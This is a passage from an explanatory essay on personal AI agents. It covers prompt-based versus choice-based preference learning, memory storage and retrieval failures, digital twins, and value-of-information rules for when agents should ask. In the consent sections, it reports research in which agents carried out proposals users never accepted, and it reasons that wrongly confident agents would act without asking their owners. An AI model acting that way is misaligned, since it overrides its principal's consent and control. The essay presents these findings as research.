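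This agent matched 73 per cent of decisions, significantly more than the agent with the human prompt and about the same as Data-AI. So words can convey nearly everything useful in the choices, but the subjects didn't find those words, even though they had the same choices in front of them. The AI-written prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the human ones. People used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction such as "go for the highest prize if the chance is decent" leaves the agent to decide what counts as decent.

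However, the AI-written prompt only summarises the choices. The result suggests that an agent could draft a description of its owner's taste for the owner to read and correct, which a list of past choices doesn't allow. It doesn't show that asking people better questions would reveal preferences that their choices don't. The result also depends on which model writes the prompt. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the human ones, although GPT-5.4 reached 74 per cent when it worked from Claude's prompts.

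Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is much weaker. They measured how close in meaning each subject's prompt was to Claude's version and found that the two agents' match rates were closer when the prompts were more alike. But their estimate implies that the absolute gap between the match rates would fall only from 16 points to about 8 as the prompts went from no similarity to complete similarity. Similarity explains only about 1 per cent of the variation between subjects.

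### Who should show and who should state

Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Data-AI did better for 46 per cent of subjects and Prompt-AI for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller among subjects who were more patient and more comfortable with AI, and larger among those whose choices followed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais.

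For example, when asked about hypothetical prizes, many people choose a certain $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $45, but many of the same people choose a 20 per cent chance of $45 over a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second question is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person who prefers the $30 in one should prefer it in the other.

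Ellis and Huang counted how often each subject reversed in this or a related way, from zero to four times. Among subjects who never did, the two agents performed about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in Prompt-AI's match rate and 2.6 in Data-AI's. For a subject with four reversals, they estimate match rates of about 61 per cent for Prompt-AI and 68 per cent for Data-AI.

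They suggest that these subjects have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. In the example, a subject who writes "I prefer the safe option" describes the first choice correctly but misdirects the agent on the second. An agent that sees both choices can at least infer that certainty made the difference. If the same holds for everyday decisions, people whose tastes are hardest to describe have the most to gain from letting the agent see their past choices.

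But people may not know that they are among them. Before the test, each subject had to give either their choices or their prompt to an agent that might decide their bonus. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that turned out better for them, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). Although 82 per cent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were wrong. Those who relied on their prompt thought it would outperform their choices, and on average it did worse.

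People may still have some idea which agent will do better, because with roughly 195 subjects left after the ties, the result is also consistent with a true success rate of 60 per cent. An agent could also count as the better one by matching just one more decision out of 13, a difference that luck could easily reverse and nobody could have foreseen. The same noise affects the split between the 46 per cent and the 28 per cent. Still, a similar misjudgement appears in a quite different setting, the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026). Its 243 participants preferred an AI that advised them, although groups earned most when they could delegate to it.

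A real owner could give the agent both his instructions and his history, and the agent would then have to decide what to do when they conflict. For Claude, the two conflicted in a quarter of decisions. When the Claude agent had both, it followed the written prompt in 67 per cent of these conflicts, while the GPT-5.4 agent did so in 49 per cent of its own. Ellis and Huang think the difference reflects how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models.

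Each decision had only two options, so when the prompt and the past choices conflicted, one of them had to be right. The overall match rates imply that the choices were right in about 56 per cent of Claude's conflicts and the prompt in about 44 per cent. Claude therefore leaned towards the less accurate source, the prompt. Following the prompt may still be better for a personal agent, because people sometimes give an instruction to override their past choices, as when a man who has taken six early flights writes "no more early flights".

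### The same goal, different instructions

Each subject in the lottery experiment had to describe a taste that nobody else could know. Imas, Lee and Misra avoided that difficulty in *Agentic Interactions* by giving every participant the same goal. Each participant wrote one prompt for an AI agent buying a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles, and one for an agent selling it. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds.

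Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between left both better off, with $4,000 to divide. At $20,500, for example, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Participants earned a bonus in proportion to their agents' gains, so they all had the same goal, and differences in taste or caution shouldn't have affected the results. They saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

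The AI agents' outcomes differed even though the agents were built on the same model and had the same goal. Many negotiations ended in an even split, others clustered at zero, and the rest were widely spread. Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the same car directly, in real time, and results varied at least as much among the AI agents as among the people. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes the spread among agents as "if anything" greater, so the safer conclusion is that delegating to AI didn't make outcomes more alike.

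Some of this spread is random, because the model can negotiate differently from the same prompt. To separate out the writers' influence, each agent was run against many counterparties. Agents that did well tended to do so repeatedly, and results varied with who had written the prompt. Measured characteristics of the writers, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about the writers beyond the prompts. Embeddings of the prompts, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, explained 63 per cent. Lists that long can also fit accidental patterns, so the 63 per cent is a sign that wording mattered a great deal rather than an exact measure of its effect.

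Imas and colleagues define machine fluency as the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective effectively. This ability varied a lot between participants and was partly predictable from their characteristics, so the researchers expect it to become a new source of inequality. It also differs from bargaining skill. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas and published notes on it, reports that the gender gap seen when people negotiated for themselves reversed when their agents negotiated for them.

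The bad sample prompts in Bronevetsky's notes set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones explained the strategy and the overall aim. Yet in the airport case, a cap on the assistant's choices made the manager better off. Whether a limit helps or hurts depends on where it is set. A buyer's agent capped at $22,000 loses nothing, because the dealer sells at that price anyway. If the buyer sets the cap at $19,000 to be safe and the seller's agent has a minimum of $21,000, the buyer and seller miss a deal worth $4,000 between them.

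Instructing an agent well also requires knowing how other agents will react to it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition the team ran, in which participants refined prompts for agents that then conducted over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better than many would have expected, and Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless ones tended to do worse. A participant who told his agent to show no mercy may have conveyed his wishes perfectly and still hurt his result. Wording doesn't always have this much influence. Bargaining instructions had no significant effect in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trading experiment among its employees.

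Imas and colleagues also introduce the term specification hazard, by analogy with the moral hazard of the estate agent. It is the risk that the model will fill the specification gap in a way the principal wouldn't have chosen. The risk arises because the instructions are incomplete and nobody can inspect the model's objective, so the result depends on how well the model's own tendencies happen to suit the principal.

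*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what those tendencies can look like. People and language models played the same trading game with coloured chips, in groups of three, and the basic models received little more than the instructions written for people. In the medium-difficulty version, the models secured 62 per cent of the largest possible gain and people 59 per cent. But the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fair and were refused more often. An owner who saw only the totals would have concluded that the agent negotiated much as he would have. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

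### From the laboratory to someone's inbox

The experiments suggest that the specification gap has two sources. Ellis and Huang's subjects had trouble describing what they wanted. Imas and colleagues told their participants exactly what to want, and many still wrote instructions that didn't achieve it. A traveller could therefore know exactly what an hour of his time is worth and still get a poor result because of how he phrases it. A better model may not help much with either problem. Imas and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference, and Ellis and Huang's main results held for both Claude and GPT-5.4. But Bronevetsky's notes suggest that the spread would shrink if developers trained agents specifically to negotiate, because results would then depend less on how the owner expressed himself.

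Past choices might not keep their advantage over instructions in ordinary life. The lottery test favoured past choices because the new questions closely resembled the old ones. In a few cases Ellis and Huang only multiplied the prizes by ten, and in most of the others they changed the numbers slightly. A personal agent may have to go from booking flights to answering a dinner invitation. It would learn almost nothing about dinners from fifty past flights, but it could apply an instruction such as "I hate being rushed" to both.

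Data-AI also saw both lotteries in every pair, so it knew which one the subject had turned down. Most everyday records don't include the rejected options. A receipt for a $700 flight doesn't show that the traveller turned down a $550 one, so the agent can't work out from it that an hour is worth at least $21 to him. An agent with long-term memory could record the options it offered, but only from the day he began using it.

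Lotteries are also simple, since a few numbers describe each one completely and only money is at stake. Ellis and Huang leave choices with many more dimensions to future work, along with cases in which what people say and what they do differ for a reason, such as wanting to look good or giving in to temptation. In those cases, it may be unclear whether the agent should match what people say or what they do.

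Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether people learn to instruct an agent better by living with its mistakes. The car negotiations give some reason for doubt, because large differences remained even though participants could practise as much as they wanted. They also had unusually clear feedback, since every practice run ended with a price. Feedback on everyday decisions can be slower. Someone whose agent declined an invitation may not find out for months that he would have enjoyed the evening.

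## How well an agent can know one person

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. For an agent to learn from its owner's corrections, a developer has to give it a memory, usually a text file or a database outside the model. Software copies parts of this memory into the model's input before each decision. Everything the agent knows about its owner when it acts comes from that input and from what the model learned about people in general during training.

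### How memory works and where it fails

Suppose a traveller has booked aisle seats for years. In March, after an overnight flight to Boston, he writes to his agent, "Window on night flights from now on. My neighbour climbed over me four times." In June he asks the agent to book a flight to Lisbon that leaves at 10.40 p.m. He should get a window seat, but the agent can lose his request at several points.

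The agent first has to record the remark. Storing every conversation in full takes a lot of space and makes the useful parts hard to find, so many systems have a model pick out what seems worth keeping. It might save the date of the Boston flight and drop the complaint. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single rule for what to keep suits everyone. In its example, Bob is planning a honeymoon over many conversations and only occasionally asks for a recipe, while Alice has a long-running cooking project and only occasionally asks about travel. A system with limited space should keep Bob's travel plans and Alice's recipes, but existing systems apply the same rule to both. In tests on 20 simulated users, memory systems kept much more of the important information when the researchers marked the conversations that mattered, but the gains were small when software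 had to identify those conversations itself.

Next, a model usually condenses what it has recorded into a short profile. The shortened entry "Prefers window seats" is wrong for the traveller's daytime flights. A profile can also present the agent's suggestions as the user's wishes. If the agent had replied in March by offering to pay for extra legroom on night flights too, and the traveller had ignored the offer, the profile might now list extra legroom among his wishes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found this error in two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86 to 100 per cent of cases.

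When the Lisbon request arrives, the software has to find the right entry. Software commonly does this by comparing the embedding of the request with those of the stored entries and fetching the closest in meaning. A request for a flight to Lisbon is closer to an earlier Lisbon trip, on which he had an aisle seat, and to a list of Lisbon restaurants than to a complaint about a neighbour on the way to Boston. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A simulated user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the agent. When the agent later had to decide how often to contact that user, one retrieval system returned the reminder without the objection and two others returned unrelated events, although all three had stored the objection. With all three, the agent chose to contact the user often.

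An agent also needs to revise old entries in its memory. Suppose the memory holds "prefers aisle seats" and a newer entry, "window on night flights". If the agent deletes the older entry, it may book window seats on daytime flights too. If it leaves the older entry unchanged, it has conflicting instructions for night flights. The best revision limits the aisle preference to daytime flights.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested revision on the simulated histories of ten invented professionals. In the three-month version, 37 per cent of the changes to each person's stored information were updates or deletions. The four language models and six memory systems they tested frequently reused outdated information. Most earlier tests would have missed this error, because they checked only whether an answer contained the right facts. Uddin and colleagues score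 each answer as

score = p − λ(1 − f)

with a minimum of zero. Here p is the share of the valid details that the answer includes, f is the share of the outdated details that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all the checks that concern outdated details. Suppose a question about the traveller's seats has two valid details, window by night and aisle by day, and one outdated detail, aisle on every flight. An answer that includes all three has p = 1, f = 0 and λ = 1/3, so it scores 0.67. An actual booking is less forgiving, because he gets only one seat.

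The step that fails most often depends on the memory system. Chen and colleagues traced the causes of agents' mistakes about what users had agreed to. With LangMem, 46 per cent of the mistakes occurred because the agent had not stored the necessary information in usable form. With A-Mem, 55 per cent occurred because the software failed to retrieve it. With MemOS, the model had the information in 47 per cent of the mistakes and still made the wrong decision. When the researchers bypassed memory and gave the model the complete history, that share rose to 71 per cent. Better storage and search would therefore prevent only some of the mistakes.

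### Digital twins

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, point out that stored preferences never cover everything, depend on context, and come from people who may contradict themselves. Even an agent with a flawless memory therefore has to predict choices it has never seen. Researchers study this ability with digital twins, language models that receive a real person's earlier answers and predict that person's answers to other questions. The earlier answers are in the model's input, so storage and retrieval can't go wrong.

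An early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built agents of 1,052 people from long interviews. The agents reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85 per cent is relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, an agent would match 68 per cent.

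Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing such agents. In early 2025, they asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions each in three waves, covering personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and well-known experiments on biased thinking. They held back each person's answers to 88 questions as a test and gave the model the rest. A fourth wave repeated those questions two to four weeks after people had first answered them.

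A prediction on a yes-or-no question scored one if right and zero if wrong. On a numerical question, it lost marks in proportion to its error. If someone chose 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicted 4, the error was a third of the range and the twin scored 0.67. On average, the twins scored 71.72 per cent and random guessing scored 59.17 per cent. When participants answered the same questions again, their later answers scored 81.72 per cent against their first.

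No agent can reliably predict a choice that varies for no identifiable reason. Suppose the traveller takes the aisle on nine daytime flights in ten and the window on the tenth, with no pattern to the exceptions. An agent does best by always choosing the aisle, and it can't expect to match more than 90 per cent of his choices. If he is tested twice, his two answers agree when both are aisle (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are window (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so he matches himself only 82 per cent of the time. People's consistency is therefore a sensible standard for a twin, but an excellent twin could slightly exceed it.

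The twins reached about 88 per cent of that standard, while random guessing reached 72 per cent. The twins therefore closed just over half of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency (12.55 of 22.55 points).

When the model received a summary of each person instead of all their answers, its accuracy fell from 71.72 to 68.02 per cent, a loss of nearly a third of what the twins had gained over guessing. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, a description Claude wrote worked almost as well as the choices themselves. That description had to cover only taste for risk, whereas a profile of a whole person has to leave out much more.

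### Knowing people and knowing a person

In the lottery experiment, an agent that knew nothing about the person still matched most choices. *Twin-2K-500* did not compare its twins with such an agent, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as people's views on hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. The twins had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, yet they were only modestly more accurate than the same model without those answers. The correlation between their predictions and people's real answers averaged 0.20, where 0 would mean the predictions didn't track the differences between people at all and 1 would mean they tracked them perfectly.

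A correlation of 0.20 helps little in the hotel example. Suppose an agent that treats the traveller as an average person typically misjudges his taste by $45. A prediction that correlates at r with people's tastes leaves 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. At r = 0.20 that is 96 per cent, so the typical error falls only to about $44. Delegating was worthwhile once the error was below $40, which would take a correlation of about 0.45.

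This calculation is probably too pessimistic for hotels. People are inconsistent, which lowers the measured correlation, so the twins may have captured people's lasting tastes better than 0.20 suggests. An agent that had seen the traveller's past hotel bookings would also have more relevant evidence than answers about his personality.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, examined both the weak correlations and the value of relevant evidence. They ran six models, some newer than the one Toubia and colleagues used, on the Twin-2K-500 data. Overall accuracy was 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, and changing the model hardly raised it.

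They measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers in two ways. The first was across people on a single question, to see whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. These correlations were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers might produce. The second was across questions for a single person, to see whether the twin reproduced the pattern of that person's answers. These correlations were medium to large, but a twin can get much of that pattern right from general information about what most people prefer. An owner who tests an agent with a varied list of questions may therefore mistake its general knowledge for knowledge of him.

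The twins were also more alike and more rational than the people they simulated. One question described a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of Toubia and colleagues' twins did. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the twins' refusal rate ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent across the five models for which they report it. Participants' answers to other questions evidently did little to help the models predict who would refuse. An agent with the same weakness would be least reliable for owners whose choices differ most from the model's standard of sensible behaviour.

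Zhang and Ma also varied the information the models had about each person. In predicting answers to a personality test, models given only the most relevant earlier answers did nearly as well as models given everything. Models given only demographic details, such as age and education, did worse. This supports the suspicion that an agent would learn almost nothing about dinner invitations from fifty past flights. It also means an owner may not need to share his whole history to get good bookings.

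A twin may be slow to adjust when a person's circumstances change. Zhang and Ma tested this with surveys that the same people answered at several points during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date, or an account of what was happening at the time, didn't consistently improve their predictions. If a traveller's tastes change because he has had a child or started a demanding job, information about the event alone may not be enough for the agent to adjust. It will probably need to see new choices or hear from him directly.

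### Memory tests over several months

Twin studies use real people, but they don't show whether an agent can learn about someone while working for them. Li and colleagues built MemPABench to test this. It covers interaction preferences, or how people want an agent to help them, such as whether it should act without confirmation, how much it should explain and when it should get in touch.

Their four users are simulated. The researchers took most of the preferences from transcripts of characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, then changed the names so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the shows. Another language model played these users in 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users reacted when the agent did something they disliked, and the agent had to learn their preferences from those reactions rather than from stated rules. Each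 user had 14 preferences at work and 14 in private life, and five of the 28 changed during the simulation.

Li and colleagues compared agents that had no memory with agents that had one of four memory systems, testing each setup with four language models. Three of the systems fetched entries that resembled the user's latest message. The fourth condensed old conversations into a file that the agent read in full every time. In another version, the researchers gave the agent the correct preference. Random choice would have been right 45.2 per cent of the time.

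| What the agent had | Right preference | Right both at work and in private, where these differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 (search) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS (search) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

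The three search systems were no better than having no memory. In a sample of decisions, they gave the agent an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111. The searches mostly returned what had happened in earlier sessions, with whom and when, and not how the user had felt about it. The last row shows that the models could choose correctly when they had the right information.

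The file helped agents keep up with changes, although they still got both the old and the new preference right in only about a quarter of cases. But the file also made them worse at keeping work and private life apart. One user wanted to handle tasks one at a time in private life but wanted the agent to organise several together at work. The file recorded the private preference as a general rule, and most of the models then applied it at work. An agent would make the same mistake if it took a preference for window seats on night flights as a preference for window seats on all flights.

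The agents also had more trouble learning what to do than how to write. They did relatively well on tone and length, and worst on how to ask for information and handle several topics at once. For some preferences, they selected the right setting but didn't follow it. In one case, an agent that had been told the user didn't want to see its reasoning selected the right setting, then gave three reasons for the date it had picked.

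These figures may overstate how well a file would serve a busy owner. An agent that makes 300 decisions a week would make about 5,000 in four months, compared with 99 sessions in the test. A file short enough to read in full each time would have to leave out far more. The simulated users were also unrealistically consistent, since their preferences stayed fixed apart from the five planned changes. Real owners sometimes choose differently for no reason, and an agent would have to tell whether a new choice reflected a lasting change or a passing mood.

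### Knowing what someone agreed to

An agent can know what its user likes and still lack permission to act on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second, even though the user may dislike sales pitches equally in both.

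They built 160 such scenarios from ten invented people's histories and counted a pair as correct only if the agent handled both versions properly. The best combination of model and memory system scored 23 per cent. Models given the complete history instead of a memory system scored between 3 and 14 per cent. One of the best combinations scored 75 per cent on a separate test of following users' changing preferences, so a high score on that kind of test is poor evidence that an agent respects what its owner agreed to.

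Remembering more could make the problem worse. Adding the text of the agent's own past proposals to one system's memory raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26 to 53 per cent. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped. With that label and extra time to reason, one model handled 73 per cent of the pairs correctly, up from 7 per cent when it had only the proposals.

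Chen and colleagues then built an add-on that records each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The add-on checks this record before any action with consequences. In one configuration, unauthorised actions fell from 44 to 8 per cent, although the agent still handled only about half of the pairs correctly.

The histories are artificial, but the ambiguity is common in real conversations. In a large collection of real chatbot logs, Chen and colleagues found that users gave no response to 24 per cent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they had agreed. In a supplementary test, agents treated silence and implicit acceptance similarly. An agent that required explicit agreement would therefore be safer, but it would ignore many arrangements that users thought they had made.

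### Recall and interpretation

An agent that remembers every fact about its owner may still misunderstand how he would weigh them. It may know that he hates night flights and that his sister lives in Lisbon, but not whether he would fly overnight to arrive in time for her birthday breakfast. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) calls remembering the facts "recall" and understanding how the owner would weigh them "interpretation", and argues that companies selling memory systems have mostly tested recall.

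Gulaya's test used the out-of-copyright autobiographies of 14 people. Software turned half of each book into a roughly 5,000-word description of how the author tended to reason and react. A language model then predicted how the author responded to situations in the other half. Five language models graded each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the author had written.

Adding the description improved the predictions on average. It helped most with questions that required interpretation and with authors who had little coverage in the model's training data. It provided most of the benefit of the full text at about a twenty-fifth of the length. However, it could make predictions worse on questions that required recall. A personal agent would therefore need a description of how its owner thinks, a record of the facts, and a way to tell which to use for each decision.

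The result is promising but preliminary. Gulaya designed both the software and the test, and language models did all the grading. Autobiographers also choose which events to tell and present themselves as fairly coherent, so one half of a book may predict the other better than a year of someone's email would predict the next year's. And the test can't show how much an agent would gain by asking its owner about the breakfast, because the test's subjects could no longer answer questions.

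## When the agent should ask before acting

An agent can ask its principal whether he would fly overnight to reach Lisbon in time for his sister's birthday breakfast. But each question takes up some of the time he hoped to save by delegating, and an agent that asks about everything is hardly better than no agent. The agent therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### The basic rule

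Suppose the agent has a best guess about what its owner wants, and the guess is right with probability p. A wrong decision costs the owner L. A question costs him c, mostly in time and interruption, and his answer settles the matter. If the agent acts on its guess, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the loss is c. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/L.

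Let c be $1. For a lunch, where a mistake costs $5, the agent can go ahead unasked if p is at least 0.80. For a non-refundable flight, where a mistake costs $400, p has to be at least 0.9975. An agent that gets one such flight in a hundred wrong should still ask, because its guess carries an expected loss of $4. The lowest p at which the agent should act without asking also depends on how much the question costs:

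| Cost of a mistake | Question costs $0.50 | Question costs $1 | Question costs $5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Never worth asking |
| $40 | 0.9875 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| $400 | 0.99875 | 0.9975 | 0.9875 |

The same question might cost 50 cents while the owner waits for a bus and $5 while he is giving a presentation.

The p in the rule applies to a single decision, and an agent's average accuracy can be a poor guide to it. Suppose an agent books 100 of these flights. It is 99.9 per cent likely to be right on 90 of them and 50 per cent likely on the other ten, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. If it never asks, its mistakes cost $2,036 on average. If it always asks, the questions cost $100. If it asks only about the ten doubtful flights, questions and mistakes together cost $46 on average. Most of that saving comes from knowing which flights are doubtful.

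Sometimes the agent can lower L instead of asking. If the airline sells a fare that the owner can cancel for $4, and he will notice a mistake in time, the agent needs a p of only 0.75 to book it without asking.

The rule assumes that the agent's p is accurate. An agent that estimates p at 0.998 when it is really 0.98 will book the flight without asking, which avoids a $1 question but carries an expected loss of $8. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four models judged their own chances of success on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Even when p is accurate, confirming a value as high as 0.9975 takes a long test record.

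The rule also assumes that the owner knows the answer. If he gets it right with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when

(q − p)L > c

With p at 0.95, asking the principal about the $400 flight saves $20 on average, before subtracting the cost of asking, if he is certain to be right, but only $4 if he is right 96 per cent of the time. If he knows less than the agent, following his answer makes things worse. The traveller in the hotel example knew his own taste but not the going rate for a room, so the agent should ask him how much comfort matters to him and look up the prices itself.

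Permission falls outside the rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, treats permission as a fixed limit on what the agent may do. In its model, the agent estimates what its owner wants but checks what he has allowed in a separate record, which changes only when he verifiably gives, alters or withdraws consent. An agent that is 99.99 per cent sure he would approve a purchase must still ask if the record doesn't cover it.

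### Value of information and assistance games

The rule is a simple application of the theory of the value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. The value of a question is how much better the agent's choice would be, on average, with the answer than without it. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same choice. For example, the agent needn't ask whether its owner wants breakfast if every suitable hotel includes it.

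The theory also covers mistakes that differ in cost. Suppose one hotel is next to the station but noisy, and another is quiet but needs a taxi. The owner loses $60 if he wants quiet and gets the noisy hotel, and $10 if he wants to be near the station and gets the quiet one. The agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that he wants to be near the station. The expected loss is then $12 for the station hotel and $8 for the quiet one. If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the quiet hotel, even though the owner probably prefers the other. Asking is worth up to $8, the expected loss it would avoid.

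In the 2010s, Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why a machine might let people overrule it. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows them. The machine therefore has its own reason to defer, because it can learn about those goals from the person's choices.

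Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cancel its owner's gym membership. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that cancelling would leave him $30 better off and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave him $40 worse off. Cancelling without asking gains $2 on average, and doing nothing gains nothing. If the agent asks first, he approves only when he would benefit, so the average gain is $18, or $17 after subtracting $1 for the cost of asking. Asking is therefore the agent's best option, even though nobody forces it to ask.

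An agent that shares its owner's goals has nothing to gain by adjusting its proposals to win approval, so Dessein's objection to vetoes does not apply here.

The agent has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. If it thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that cancelling would benefit its owner, cancelling gains $29.30 on average and asking gains $28.70, so it should cancel without asking. The difference grows if the owner makes mistakes. If he wrongly approves or refuses one time in ten, asking is still much better than acting when the agent is 60 per cent sure, but it gains only $25.69 when the agent is 99 per cent sure. An agent that is wrongly confident would therefore act without asking, believing that this is best for its owner.

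Assistance games describe how an agent should behave if its only aim is to serve its owner and it reasons correctly about its own uncertainty. Developers did not build today's language models as players in such a game, so researchers have to test whether the models ask when they should.

### Answers that serve later decisions

The basic rule counts only the decision at hand, but many answers remain useful. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that its owner likes coriander. A wrong guess costs $5, so the expected loss on one lunch is 50 cents, and a $1 question isn't worth asking. The same is true of the next lunch and the one after that. If he doesn't complain about a disappointing lunch, the agent can go on like this for years. Over 40 lunches with coriander, the expected loss is $20. For a lasting preference that matters in n future decisions, the agent should ask when

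n(1 − p)L > c

In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reasons this way. It adds up how much an answer would improve the tasks it expects to do in future, then subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something private. In their illustration, the agent subtracts 0.15 for asking about seat preference, and the answer improves each later booking by 0.05. The question isn't worth asking for one booking, but it is for four, which gain 0.20 in total.

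The new agent was tested on synthetic users with 27 attributes each, such as seat preference or hotel budget. About half of these were unknown to the agent at the start. Over 20 tasks, 34 per cent of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth the question only because the agent would use the answer repeatedly, as with seat preference. An agent that valued each question by the current task alone learned 5 per cent of these, while the new agent learned 80 per cent.

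The benefit to users was much smaller than those percentages suggest. Among users with at least one such preference, the new agent scored 13.73 in total after costs, compared with 13.46 for the agent that considered only the current task. Across all users over ten tasks, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06). The new agent also asked too many questions. An ideal planner that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks asked about only 45 per cent of these preferences. It never needed to ask before the first task that used the answer, so an agent can consider future uses of an answer and still wait to ask until a task needs it.

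Asking without regard to cost was worse than not asking at all. Over ten tasks, an agent that asked about everything scored 4.92 after costs, and one that asked nothing scored 6.29. A language model that picked the facts it rated most worth knowing scored 5.63. It asked about all the distractors Wang and colleagues had included, which are attributes that look personal but never affect a task.

### Asking early enough

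An answer can also arrive too late. If an agent has already booked the flights, the hotel and the car for the wrong week, learning the right dates is worth less than it was at the start. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on it)

To measure the effect, the researchers removed one piece of information from each work task, such as writing code or using online tools, and supplied it at a chosen point while the agent worked. The agents could not ask for it. Each agent had three attempts per task, and the researchers counted a success if at least one attempt worked.

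On short tasks with online tools, agents benefited most from learning a missing part of the goal early. Those that never learned it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those told a tenth of the way through and 44 per cent for those told halfway. Telling them later made no difference. The benefit of supplying missing input, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly. These results come from small groups of tasks, and the pattern did not hold in code repair, where agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those that never learned it.

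In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If personal tasks work similarly, an agent planning a trip should find out what the trip is for before it compares hotels, but can wait to ask which passport to use.

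### What agents can infer and what they must ask

Before an agent can apply any of these rules, it has to work out what information is missing and where it might find it. A request such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the number of people. The restaurant's name is inferable information, which the agent can recover from its owner's past behaviour or records. The time and party size are ask-only information, which no record contains. Asking which restaurant the owner means would waste his time, but assuming a table for two could leave too few seats for his guests.

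*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell the difference. Its 130 tasks run on the simulated iPhone of an invented person, Jordan Avery, with 26 imitation apps. Each agent receives a log of 3,051 events from Jordan's past, such as bookings, payments and messages, so it doesn't need a memory system that might lose them. It can also ask Jordan questions. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

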